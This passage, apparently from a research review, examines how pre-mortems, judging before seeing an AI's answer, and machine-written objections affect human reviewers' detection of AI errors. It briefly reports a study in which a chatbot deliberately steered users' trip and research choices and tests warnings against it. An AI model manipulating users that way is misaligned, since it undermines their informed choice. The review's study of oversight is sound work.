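### What happens to confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 influenza. They compared five conditions, including a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, wrote that they could find no empirical evidence that the pre-mortem works, although this experiment had already appeared in the proceedings of a conference on crisis response.

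According to Collins's summary, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. The cons-only group is the most useful comparison because it also looked only for weaknesses, so something else must have caused the extra loss of confidence. The researchers attribute it to both the certainty of failure and the focus on reasons for it, which fits what Mitchell and her colleagues found.

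The recovery in confidence is harder to interpret. The students may have felt better about the plan because they had improved it, or because they had just spent several minutes being constructive. The group whose confidence had fallen furthest also had the most room to recover. Nobody put the plan into effect, so there is no way to tell whether the students were too confident at the start, in the middle or at the end.

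Two smaller experiments followed from the same line of work. For *Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach, which required everyone to change their email password within five days. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely (the pre-mortem), some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and some did an unrelated task. All of them rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after. Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the other two (p = 0.024). Students who imagined success did not differ from those who did the unrelated task, so imagining and explaining a future outcome isn't enough to lower confidence unless that outcome is a failure.

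Ratings of how well students understood the plan followed a similar pattern, though the difference was only marginally significant. The pattern could mean that students usefully discovered hidden complications in a simple plan, or that thinking about a disaster makes people rate everything lower.

In the other experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem alone or with a group. Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between the two. (The statistics they print, an F of 0.85 and a p of 0.772, don't match, but neither would be significant.) If working alone is as good, a lone reviewer could use the method, and social permission would matter less than Klein thinks. But with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The students also had no boss present and no careers at stake, so they had little reason to keep quiet about their doubts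 even without the exercise.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) are more critical of the method in *Problems with Premortems*, which reports the largest set of experiments on it. They ran three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants worked alone on their own predictions or goals. The work appeared as a poster and then in the *Academy of Management Proceedings*.

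| Task | Participants | Paid for results |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting basketball playoffs | 937 | Yes |
| Predicting fantasy football | 708 | Yes |
| Meeting a health goal | 615 | No |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

People first made their prediction or set their goal. Some then imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Others imagined that they had done well, which the researchers call a "preparade", or imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad. Some studies also had a group that skipped this step. Everyone then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction. In most of the studies, they reported their confidence afterwards.

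The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. People who imagined failure gave more reasons outside their control, such as weather or bad luck, while those who imagined success gave themselves more credit. *Problems with Premortems* reports no difference between the groups in whether people took action to improve their results.

The last of these findings is the most damaging, because Klein's exercise is supposed to end with a better plan, and these people became less sure of their predictions without doing more about them. What they blamed may help explain this. A person can't do much about the weather, but someone who blames not having looked at the injury reports can go and read them. A fairer test of Klein's method would have included the step in which a team reads out its reasons and decides what to fix, but a form for individual reviewers would probably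 leave that step out too.

### Whether people plan or perform better

A few studies measured more than confidence. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* reports an experiment in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

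The plan came from a real case, so the researchers knew of serious problems that the original planners had not foreseen. Pre-mortem teams identified more of those problems. A panel of senior faculty, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored the teams' risks for creativity and plausibility. Pre-mortem teams produced more risks that scored above 70 on both, and they also proposed better changes to the plan.

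This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem can identify true causes, not merely produce more causes. The comparison is also demanding, because the brainstorming teams were looking for risks too. But at that team size, 101 people make only about 20 teams. Gallop reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, so presumably not in all of them. The results also count the real problems each team found but not the false alarms, and judging reviewers requires both.

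*Premortem light* (2016) reports a test of a shortened pre-mortem on 48 army officer cadets at Michigan Technological University (a later account gives the number as 52). Each small team took on six unfamiliar physical challenges, doing a short pre-mortem before three of them and evaluating its plan in the usual way before the other three. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans, were less likely to get stuck on one idea and made fewer errors. They took no longer over the course as a whole.

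The cadets' errors were real, and each team served as its own comparison. But the usual way of evaluating a plan may have involved very little, so any structured pause might have helped. Liu's judges did about as well after waiting a minute as after writing reasons. In *Tackling upcoming projects*, Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023) tested an exercise that focuses on success. Some of 119 three-person teams discussed what results they wanted, what would help or hinder them, and how they would proceed before starting a puzzle task, while the others skipped the discussion. The results suggested that the discussion could improve performance and communication, even though nobody had to imagine a failure.

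Two further experiments at Michigan Tech compared the pre-mortem with a similar method, in which people think through a worst-case scenario. When 72 members of university organisations evaluated their own groups' plans for an engineering task, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. When 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons. The second experiment is a little closer to review, because reviewers also judge something that somebody else made, but the researchers again counted reasons and had no list of true faults to compare them with.

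Teams may not act on the problems they list. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through a year-long project. Early in the year, the teams listed an average of 17.8 different reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent failure. One of the main worries was that the games were too complicated, with too many levels or branching storylines. Surprisingly few teams then simplified their designs. The study had no comparison group, but its result resembles that of Gandhi and colleagues. People can predict a failure quite well and still not act to prevent it, perhaps in this case because they wanted to build the extra levels.

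The largest field record, from EFCOG, covers 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. They took about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks. Projects later entered 425 risks in their official registers, of which 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems and the rest from later reviews of each part of the project.

The pre-mortem came first, so its 74% includes risks that any method would have found. The later reviews found serious and minor risks in roughly the same proportions as the pre-mortems had, so the risks the pre-mortems missed were not just trivial ones. EFCOG also judged the method by its speed, which was one risk, with a plan for handling it, every five and a half minutes. Neither figure depends on whether any of the risks came true.

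### Lower confidence and better judgement

Most of these experiments measured confidence, and lowering it is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Even then, it may not help them decide. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a survey of doctors training in anaesthesia, distinguishes overconfidence from confidence discrimination. Overconfidence is the share of answers a person is confident about minus the share that are correct. Confidence discrimination is how much more often the person is correct when confident than when not.

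Suppose a reviewer feels sure that all 100 of the day's outputs are correct, but only 80 are. After a pre-mortem, the reviewer feels sure of only 80, so overconfidence falls from 20 points to zero. But if the reviewer doubts 20 outputs at random, about 16 of those are correct, as are about 64 of the 80 the reviewer still trusts. Both groups are 80% correct, so confidence discrimination is zero and the doubts don't help the reviewer choose which outputs to check.

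Now suppose the reviewer doubts 16 wrong outputs and four correct ones. Only 20% of the doubted outputs are correct, compared with 95% of the trusted ones. The reviewer is now much better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, but overconfidence falls by the same amount as before.

The experiments by Veinott and colleagues and by Keysor and colleagues could not distinguish between these cases, because each student rated only one plan. Researchers would have to give each person several plans, some with serious flaws planted in them, and see whether a pre-mortem lowers confidence more in the flawed plans than in the sound ones. If it lowers confidence in both equally, it has only moved the threshold.

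Moving the threshold can still help people who accept too readily, such as Anthropic's testers. But in Berger and colleagues' pooled data, people more often made the mistake of rejecting good advice that contradicted them. A pre-mortem on the advice would probably make them reject even more of it.

### From one plan to a queue of outputs

Suppose a coding agent proposes to reset a project to its last saved version, and the programmer sees the prompt, "You approved this command and it was a disaster. What happened?" The programmer would soon think of unsaved work and could check for it within seconds by listing the unsaved changes with one command. The pre-mortem works in this case because the imagined cause leads to a quick check.

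The next command only lists the files in a folder, but the programmer still has to invent a disaster for it. By the 50th harmless command, the programmer has stopped imagining failures and pastes a stock phrase. Klein opens his article by saying that projects fail at a spectacular rate, so a team that assumes failure is often right. A reviewer who assumes failure for each of 100 outputs, ten of which are wrong, is mistaken 90 times. Even in a single session, 20 experienced planners wrote from the present instead of looking back from an imagined future, so a reviewer is unlikely to keep up the pretence all day.

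A reviewer who does keep up the pre-mortems faces a different problem. The team can respond to a plausible worry by adjusting its plan, which usually does little harm even if the worry was groundless. But many review screens offer only "accept" and "reject", so a worry that the reviewer can't check either has no effect or becomes a rejection. If repeated pre-mortems lowered reviewer A's threshold from 0.67 to 0.2 and left d′ unchanged, A would catch between seven and eight of the ten errors instead of six, but reject about 12 correct outputs instead of five. Right decisions would fall from 91 to about 86. An employer who is most concerned about missed errors might accept that, but could get the same result by telling reviewers to be stricter.

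Time is also a problem. Three minutes of silent writing is negligible for a year-long project, but spending three minutes on each of 200 permission prompts would take ten hours.

A reviewer also has less to draw on than a project team, whose members know the plan and bring different experience to it. Someone looking at a risk score may not know how the software produced it, and after struggling to think of causes of failure may even feel reassured, as Sanna's students did. Reviewers may also blame outside factors, as Gandhi's participants did when they imagined failing and thought of luck and the weather. A reviewer might write "the model may have made a mistake" or "the data may be out of date", which are always possible and don't identify a specific problem. Asking what the reviewer overlooked might work better because the answer would be something to check, though it may also make people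 defensive.

Social permission also works differently. A reviewer working alone shouldn't need a pre-mortem to criticise a coding agent, which has no feelings to hurt. The caseworker whose manager chose the risk-scoring tool does need one, because criticising the tool means criticising the manager. If everyone has to explain how a score could have gone wrong, nobody stands out for doing so. But an organisation that makes pre-mortems compulsory will probably want to keep the answers. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, worry that the results of a pre-mortem in government could leak to the press or Congress, and that participants could use the exercise to water down a strategy. They have therefore run pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. A caseworker who knows that the answer will stay on file, next to a signature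 approving the score, has good reason to describe only a minor failure.

A better use might be to hold one pre-mortem on the review process itself, before the queue opens. The programmer's team could assume that six months from now an approved command has wiped a customer database, and spend an hour working out how that happened. Perhaps the command looked like a routine clean-up, or the prompt didn't show which server it would run on. The team could then change the prompt, or list a few commands that always need a second look. This is much closer to what Klein designed, because the people involved know the work, they can change the plan, and the failure is quite likely to happen to somebody. Reviewers would also learn what to look for, as participants did in the one kind of training that worked in Skitka's experiment. The experiments described here didn't test this use, but a company with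 several teams could do so by holding the session with half of them and planting the same errors in every team's queue.

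## Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's answer

An organisation can hide the machine's answer until reviewers have recorded their own, unlike in a pre-mortem, where people look for faults in something they have already seen. Hiding the answer is one kind of cognitive forcing, a term for interface steps that make users think or commit themselves before they can accept a machine's suggestion.

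Recording a judgement first suits outputs that answer a question the reviewer could also answer alone, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. A programmer can't judge a coding agent's command before seeing it, and could at most write down what the agent should do next. In most experiments on judging first, people made a decision with advice from an AI, which is more like reviewing a diagnosis or a risk score than approving commands.

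### What a first answer is worth

Suppose a caseworker reads a file, records "low risk", and then sees that the software rates the person "high". The software can't have influenced the caseworker's rating, so the disagreement is a sign that one of them is wrong. If the caseworker had seen "high" first, they might have read the whole file as the history of a dangerous person and never noticed a conflict.

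Suppose also that the software is right on 90 of 100 files and the caseworker, working alone, on 80. If there are only two possible ratings and the mistakes are independent, the two will disagree on 26 files. Those include eight of the software's ten errors and 18 files it rated correctly. If the caseworker rejected the score at every disagreement, d′ would be a respectable 1.7 or so. But the caseworker would be right on only 80 files, ten fewer than someone who accepted every score unread.

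So judging first improves accuracy here only if the caseworker looks again at the 26 disputed files and gets more than 18 of them right. That will be hard for someone who has started to defend their first answer, as people in Tetlock's experiments did once they had committed to a position. A file that misleads the software may also mislead the caseworker, and their agreement will then make a wrong score look more reliable.

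### Choosing ingredients with an unreliable AI

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine and applied it to AI advice. They analysed the answers of 199 crowdworkers who looked at pictures of meals and, for each meal, had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. On a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

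The researchers tested three forcing designs. In one, people chose both ingredients before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the last, they had to wait 30 seconds while they were shown a message that the AI was processing the image. Nobody had to write down a reason or say why the AI might be wrong, although later papers sometimes describe the study that way. The confusion may come from the medical techniques that inspired the study, one of which is to have a doctor explicitly rule out an alternative.

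Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, or had no AI. The table gives the averages, with the three forcing designs combined.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
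| Made it when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

With forcing, people missed considerably fewer of the AI's errors, but people who had no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so forcing probably did some harm when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also interprets the experiment as showing that forcing reduced reliance on correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones.

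On these figures, d′ rose from about 0.2 to about 0.5, and the threshold fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. People became somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones and readier to reject both. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and the five-point loss on correct suggestions could be due to chance. If there was no real loss, d′ rose further, to about 0.6.

It is less clear that judging first caused the benefit. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, and only one of them made people record an answer. Liu's judges also gained about as much from waiting a minute as from writing. There is still a reason to prefer judging first. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* treats forcing as a change in the effort required, and someone who has already chosen an ingredient saves no effort by copying the AI's, while someone who has waited 30 seconds can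 still copy it without having thought about the meal.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 when they saw the AI's suggestion at once. They also trusted the AI a little less and were less keen to use it often, but neither difference was significant, and they didn't find the task more difficult. The stronger sign of a trade-off is that people did best on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted least. This correlation could partly arise because catching an AI's mistakes gives people good reason to trust it less.

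*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports Buçinca's view that participants disliked the interventions. Riva, another researcher, suggests in the same article that doctors and lawyers may tolerate more friction than consumers.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best replacements from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two groups gained about equally at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the high scorers' advantage appeared only in the harder, two-part choice. The high scorers' trust in the AI also fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with forcing, while the other group's did not change.

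### Experts who keep their first answer

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of having professionals make a judgement before seeing an AI tool's answer. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with a tool that flagged the findings it predicted were present. Eleven saw the flags immediately. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the flags and could change their diagnosis.

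After seeing the AI's answers, the eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, equivalent to about 5% of the ones that conflicted with the AI. Yet the AI was more accurate, matching the verdict of a panel of expert radiologists on 94% of findings, compared with 90% for the eight radiologists. They disagreed with the AI on about 11% of findings. Since each finding was either present or absent, the AI must have been right in roughly two-thirds of these disagreements.

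Judging first may still have given radiologists some protection against the AI's errors. On the findings that radiologists are least likely to dispute, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its flags at once. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. These gaps are weak evidence because there were so few radiologists, but they fit the pattern in the meal experiment.

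The radiologists who judged first took no longer overall, but they found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Both groups wanted a colleague's opinion on about 1% of findings. But when a radiologist identified something the AI hadn't flagged, those who had seen the flags from the start wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had judged first. When the AI had flagged the same finding, the figures were 1% and 3%. Seeing the AI's answer early may therefore have made radiologists doubt their findings more when the AI disagreed and less when it agreed.

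Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing radiologists the AI's answer immediately, but asking for written reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. Because radiologists wouldn't have to justify agreeing, this would discourage them from rejecting the AI's answer where a missed error could be most harmful.

Some of the stubbornness may come from confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants who had answered first. The surer people were of their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after the researchers controlled for whether each answer was correct. The researchers ran this analysis after the fact, on a small group. Liu's judges were more confident when they gave a verdict before their reasons, so people might be less willing to change an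 answer they gave without reasons than one they reached by writing out their reasons.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately and accepting their answer if they agree. If they don't, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this using existing human decisions from their ten datasets, and accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than when people received AI advice.

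The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, about twice as often as people who received its advice. But they rejected its answer in only 47% of the disagreements where it was wrong, much less often than the advised group. Their d′ was about 0.48, slightly above the advised group's 0.43. Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the AI's answers, which helped because the AI was right in most disagreements. An employer worried mainly about missed errors could end up worse off, and would need a second person for 22% to 49% of cases.

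### Heart sounds and psychiatric emergencies

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Their accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six remarked without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

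One group formed its own view of each sound before seeing the AI's answer. Neely reports that this did not improve performance. In the last block, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

This is odd, because sticking to one's own answer can do no harm when the machine is always wrong. The physicians' own first answers may have been poor, since the researchers had deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block. A physician who made the same mistake as the AI would then have taken its answer as confirmation. The 13-point gap could also be due to chance, since the groups were small and Neely reports no significance test for it. The last block contained no correct outputs, so it can't show how many correct outputs each group would have rejected.

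*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies, with recommendations from an AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among people with low need for cognition.

A separate experiment on a similar task helps explain why this kind of error is hard to catch. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI, but when a biased AI recommended what to do, they sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men.

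Any single recommendation to call the police may look reasonable, so a reviewer could examine each one carefully and still miss a bias that shows only across many cases. Recording a decision first should at least preserve people's unbiased judgement, unless they then change it to match the recommendation. A simpler remedy in the same experiment was to have the AI describe the situation with a flag instead of recommending an action. People who saw these flags kept their unbiased decisions, perhaps because they still had to work out the response themselves.

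### Why judging first helped in some tasks

The results most likely differ because people could have found the error unaided in some studies but not in others. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people without AI chose the right ingredient from a list of ten about half the time, so a first answer was a useful check. The mismatched heart sounds probably gave physicians much less information to judge by. In the caseworker example, someone who is right on only half the files when working alone will disagree with correct and incorrect scores equally often, which makes d′ zero. Similarly, Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking scheme did worse than AI advice with explanations on only one task, detecting fake hotel reviews, which people could barely distinguish from real ones (51.1% accuracy).

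The outcome also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If it is wrong on a quarter of cases, as in the meal experiment, people who stick to their own answers will catch a fair number of errors. The veterinary AI was wrong on only 6% of findings, so there were fewer errors to catch and more good advice to wrongly reject. But the error rate can't explain the result in the last block of heart sounds, where the AI's constant errors should have favoured the physicians who judged first.

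Participants in the meal and X-ray experiments recorded only their answers, so those experiments don't show what written reasons would add. Writing may not add much. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer their choices. Warnings at the moment of steering reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the share was 63.0%, not significantly different from either figure. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and participants wrote after seeing the recommendation rather than before.

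Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, come closer to testing the effect of writing down reasons first. They randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start of each written case or after working on it alone. The second group first wrote down possible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, and next steps. The AI then gave its own analysis and commented on where the two agreed and disagreed.

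These physicians scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Physicians who had the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly different, although they scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The physicians who wrote first were much more willing to change their minds than the radiologists had been. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. Writing down evidence on both sides may have kept them open to persuasion. But they also received the AI's reasons for disagreeing and had to confirm or revise each answer, and either could explain the difference. The researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial provides little evidence on whether writing first helps people reject a bad answer.

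In the trial, the physicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it was drawing on them anyway, so that its agreement partly reflected the physician's own view. To prevent this, an employer would have to keep the reviewer's answer from the AI until it had produced its own.

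## Asking reviewers how an automated output could be wrong

Where reviewers can't judge a case before seeing the machine's output, an organisation can still ask them to look for faults in the output. The wording of the question may matter a lot. A reviewer can answer "Any concerns?" with "no" and move on, but they have to give the output some thought to say what it assumes or why it failed. A machine could also write the objections, which saves the reviewer time but may give them less reason to think. Most experiments on these questions used AI outputs with known errors, so they are closer to real review than the experiments on pre-mortems, although many of the reviewers were crowdworkers.

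### An experiment with faulty plans

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a pre-mortem on AI output. They recruited 214 people online to review work by OpenAI's GPT-4o on five writing tasks. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed it. Everyone reviewed the same plans and drafts.

Three of the plans contained a planted error, which the draft repeated. The plan for analysing user reviews of a productivity app included a step to emphasise the positives, so the report played down a long list of complaints about syncing and reminders. The plan for summarising a council meeting left out the action items the task had asked for. The plan for summarising a news article about new research on when Anne Frank died included irrelevant steps about themes and her legacy. The other two outputs, a short library notice and a persuasive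 essay, had no planted error.

Participants first rated how ready each output was to use. A control group of 60 then clicked a button to proceed. A second group of 45 chose at least one step of the plan and stated the assumption behind it. Another 50 picked the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed. The last 59 did both exercises, starting with the assumptions. Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it, which could earn them a bonus if it was good. The researchers used this feedback to count missed errors and false rejections.

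People who answered the what-if question missed more errors than people who looked for assumptions (χ² = 10.25, p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size implies a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points, unless the errors were very easy or very hard to spot. The what-if group was also less accurate across all five tasks (χ² = 7.20, p = 0.04). Neither group differed significantly from the control group on any of these measures, so the assumptions question may have helped, the what-if question may have done harm, or both may have had a small effect.

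The assumptions group also had the lowest rate of false rejections, though none of the differences in that rate were significant. Fewer mistakes of both kinds would suggest that this group was better at telling sound outputs from flawed ones, not just more willing to reject. But the experiment measured false rejections on only two sound outputs, one of them a 45-word library notice. The statistical tests also appear to treat one person's answers on several tasks as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

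Users' helpfulness ratings for the what-if question and the assumptions question did not differ significantly, although the paper's abstract states that users found the what-if question more helpful. People did rate doing both exercises as more helpful, but the group that did both did not miss significantly fewer errors than any other group. The researchers also interviewed 12 people who had tried each question separately, and six liked the assumptions question best while four preferred the what-if question. An employer would learn little about which prompt catches errors by asking reviewers which one they liked.

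### A regression that points the other way

In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues reanalyse accuracy with a regression that accounts for repeated answers from the same person, differences between tasks, and traits such as open-minded thinking. The assumptions question had the best raw results, but in this regression it multiplied the odds of accurate feedback by 0.45 relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). Taken literally, this means the question more than halved people's odds of judging an output correctly.

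| Group | Rank on raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy as printed | Adjusted accuracy if the coding is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both exercises | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The adjusted figures put the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw ones. Adjusting for personal traits can reorder groups, but a complete reversal would be surprising when the researchers had assigned people to groups in rotation. The difference between tasks also reverses. People were less accurate on the faulty outputs than on the sound ones in the raw results, but more accurate on the faulty ones in the regression.

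All of this would happen if mistakes were coded as 1 and correct answers as 0. The appendix defines 1 as a correct answer, but elsewhere it treats the assumptions group's low figure as meaning fewer mistakes. If the coding is reversed, the assumptions question did better than no question, which the raw comparisons did not show. Reversed coding would not explain why the odds ratio between the assumptions and control groups has a p-value of 0.002 while the appendix's direct comparison of the same groups gives 0.33. The usual corrections could not explain so large a difference either.

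Only reanalysing the data could settle this. In the raw results, looking for assumptions worked better than asking the what-if question, but it is still unclear whether either helps at all.

### How the what-if question differs from a pre-mortem

People in the what-if group answered the question "What happens if this step fails or changes?", and the instructions allowed the answer "No impact". They started from a possible cause, one step going wrong, and worked forward to its effects. In a pre-mortem, people take the failure as certain and work back to its causes, so this group's results don't show that pre-mortems are ineffective.

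The question also implies that the plan is sound unless something disrupts it. Someone who picks "categorise the reviews by theme" and writes that the report would not work without it has given a reason to like the plan. The AI caused the damage by carrying out the step about emphasising the positives, so imagining that the step had failed would not reveal the problem.

The other planted errors were no easier to find this way. The error in the council plan was a missing step, and people could only choose from the steps that were there. The errors in the plan about Anne Frank were irrelevant steps, which few people would name as the most critical.

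The assumptions group, by contrast, could open possible answers that GPT-4o had written for each step, and some of these nearly revealed the error. For the last step of the council plan, one option was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness", although the task had asked for action items. Participants had to open the options for only one step, but on average they opened several. The what-if group got the same blank template every time. The gap between the groups could therefore come from GPT-4o's hints as much as from the kind of thinking involved.

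A fairer test would ask one group "The design team threw this report out. Why?" and another "What does this report assume?", and give both an empty text box. Someone who had skimmed the app reviews might well answer the first question by saying that the report buried the complaints.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes an exercise closer to Klein's. A project group would describe a bad outcome, then trace it back to its causes and to the points the group was most likely to have misjudged. Any new insight would go into the safety case, the written argument that a system is safe. The paper only proposes this exercise, and does so for one large group decision rather than a queue of small ones.

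The interviews suggest that either question might help, because both sent people back to steps of the plan and source documents they had skipped. One participant had skimmed the app report and didn't know where to begin checking it. When asked for an assumption, they went back to one step and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information it had not been given. The what-if question could do this too, since several people used it to double-check the plan's logic instead of imagining consequences. However, one called it "more mental work than I expected".

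### Objections written by a machine

GPT-4o's hints raise the possibility that a model could write all the objections. People often struggle to argue against a conclusion, as Koriat's volunteers did, whereas a language model can produce an objection to any output in seconds. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an earlier result in which people who saw model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided, though that figure does not measure false alarms.

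*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) looked at both kinds of mistake. Graduates answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 decisions, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their own. Afterwards they learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI to control its error rate, which was 29% in the main version and 36% in a version that overstated its confidence.

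When doctors disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust in the AI was high and 8% if it was lower. The researchers therefore tried showing an objection, which they call a counter-explanation, only when someone had just rated their trust at 9 or 10. The AI's answer stayed the same, but the objection gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Other participants saw an objection every time, and a control group never saw one. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

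When people's trust in the AI was high, these occasional objections reduced missed errors by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20% compared with the control group. The sum of the missed-error and false-rejection rates fell by 19–36%. The largest fall in the sum exceeds the largest fall in missed errors, so people in at least one setting must also have rejected good advice less often, and they seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad. These figures cover only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer.

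Constant objections helped less. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse when they always saw an objection than when they never saw one. They may have stopped reading the objections, which would be somewhat reasonable, because an AI that always objects also objects to its correct answers. In one published example, the AI correctly diagnosed a hoarse seven-year-old with acute laryngitis, then suggested that the pain in his right tonsil might point to something else.

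Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. In a separate test with the science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait ten seconds before deciding whenever their trust was high. People also missed fewer errors in this test, even though they had no objection to read.

A smaller experiment used a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on the science questions. The model generated ten lines of reasoning for each question and gave the most common answer. When participants' trust was high, they also saw a line of reasoning that had led to the other answer, if there was one. In those cases, missed errors fell from 56.4% without this help to 42.4% with it. This seems better than requesting an objection to every output, because participants see an objection only when some of the model's reasoning leads to a different answer.

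The timing would be hard to copy in ordinary review. The participants rated their trust after every decision and always learned the right answer, but reviewers often don't learn it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of past decisions, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust participants reported. An employer could use a cruder trigger, such as 20 acceptances in a row, but those 20 outputs might simply have been correct.

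### When supplied reasons replace checking

Explaining an AI's uncertainty to reviewers can lead them to skip the evidence, which is not always desirable. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict. Some also saw machine-written reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as conflicts in the evidence. Others saw reasons for the verdict, and a control group saw no reasons, only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

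| | Reasons for uncertainty | Reasons for verdict | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |

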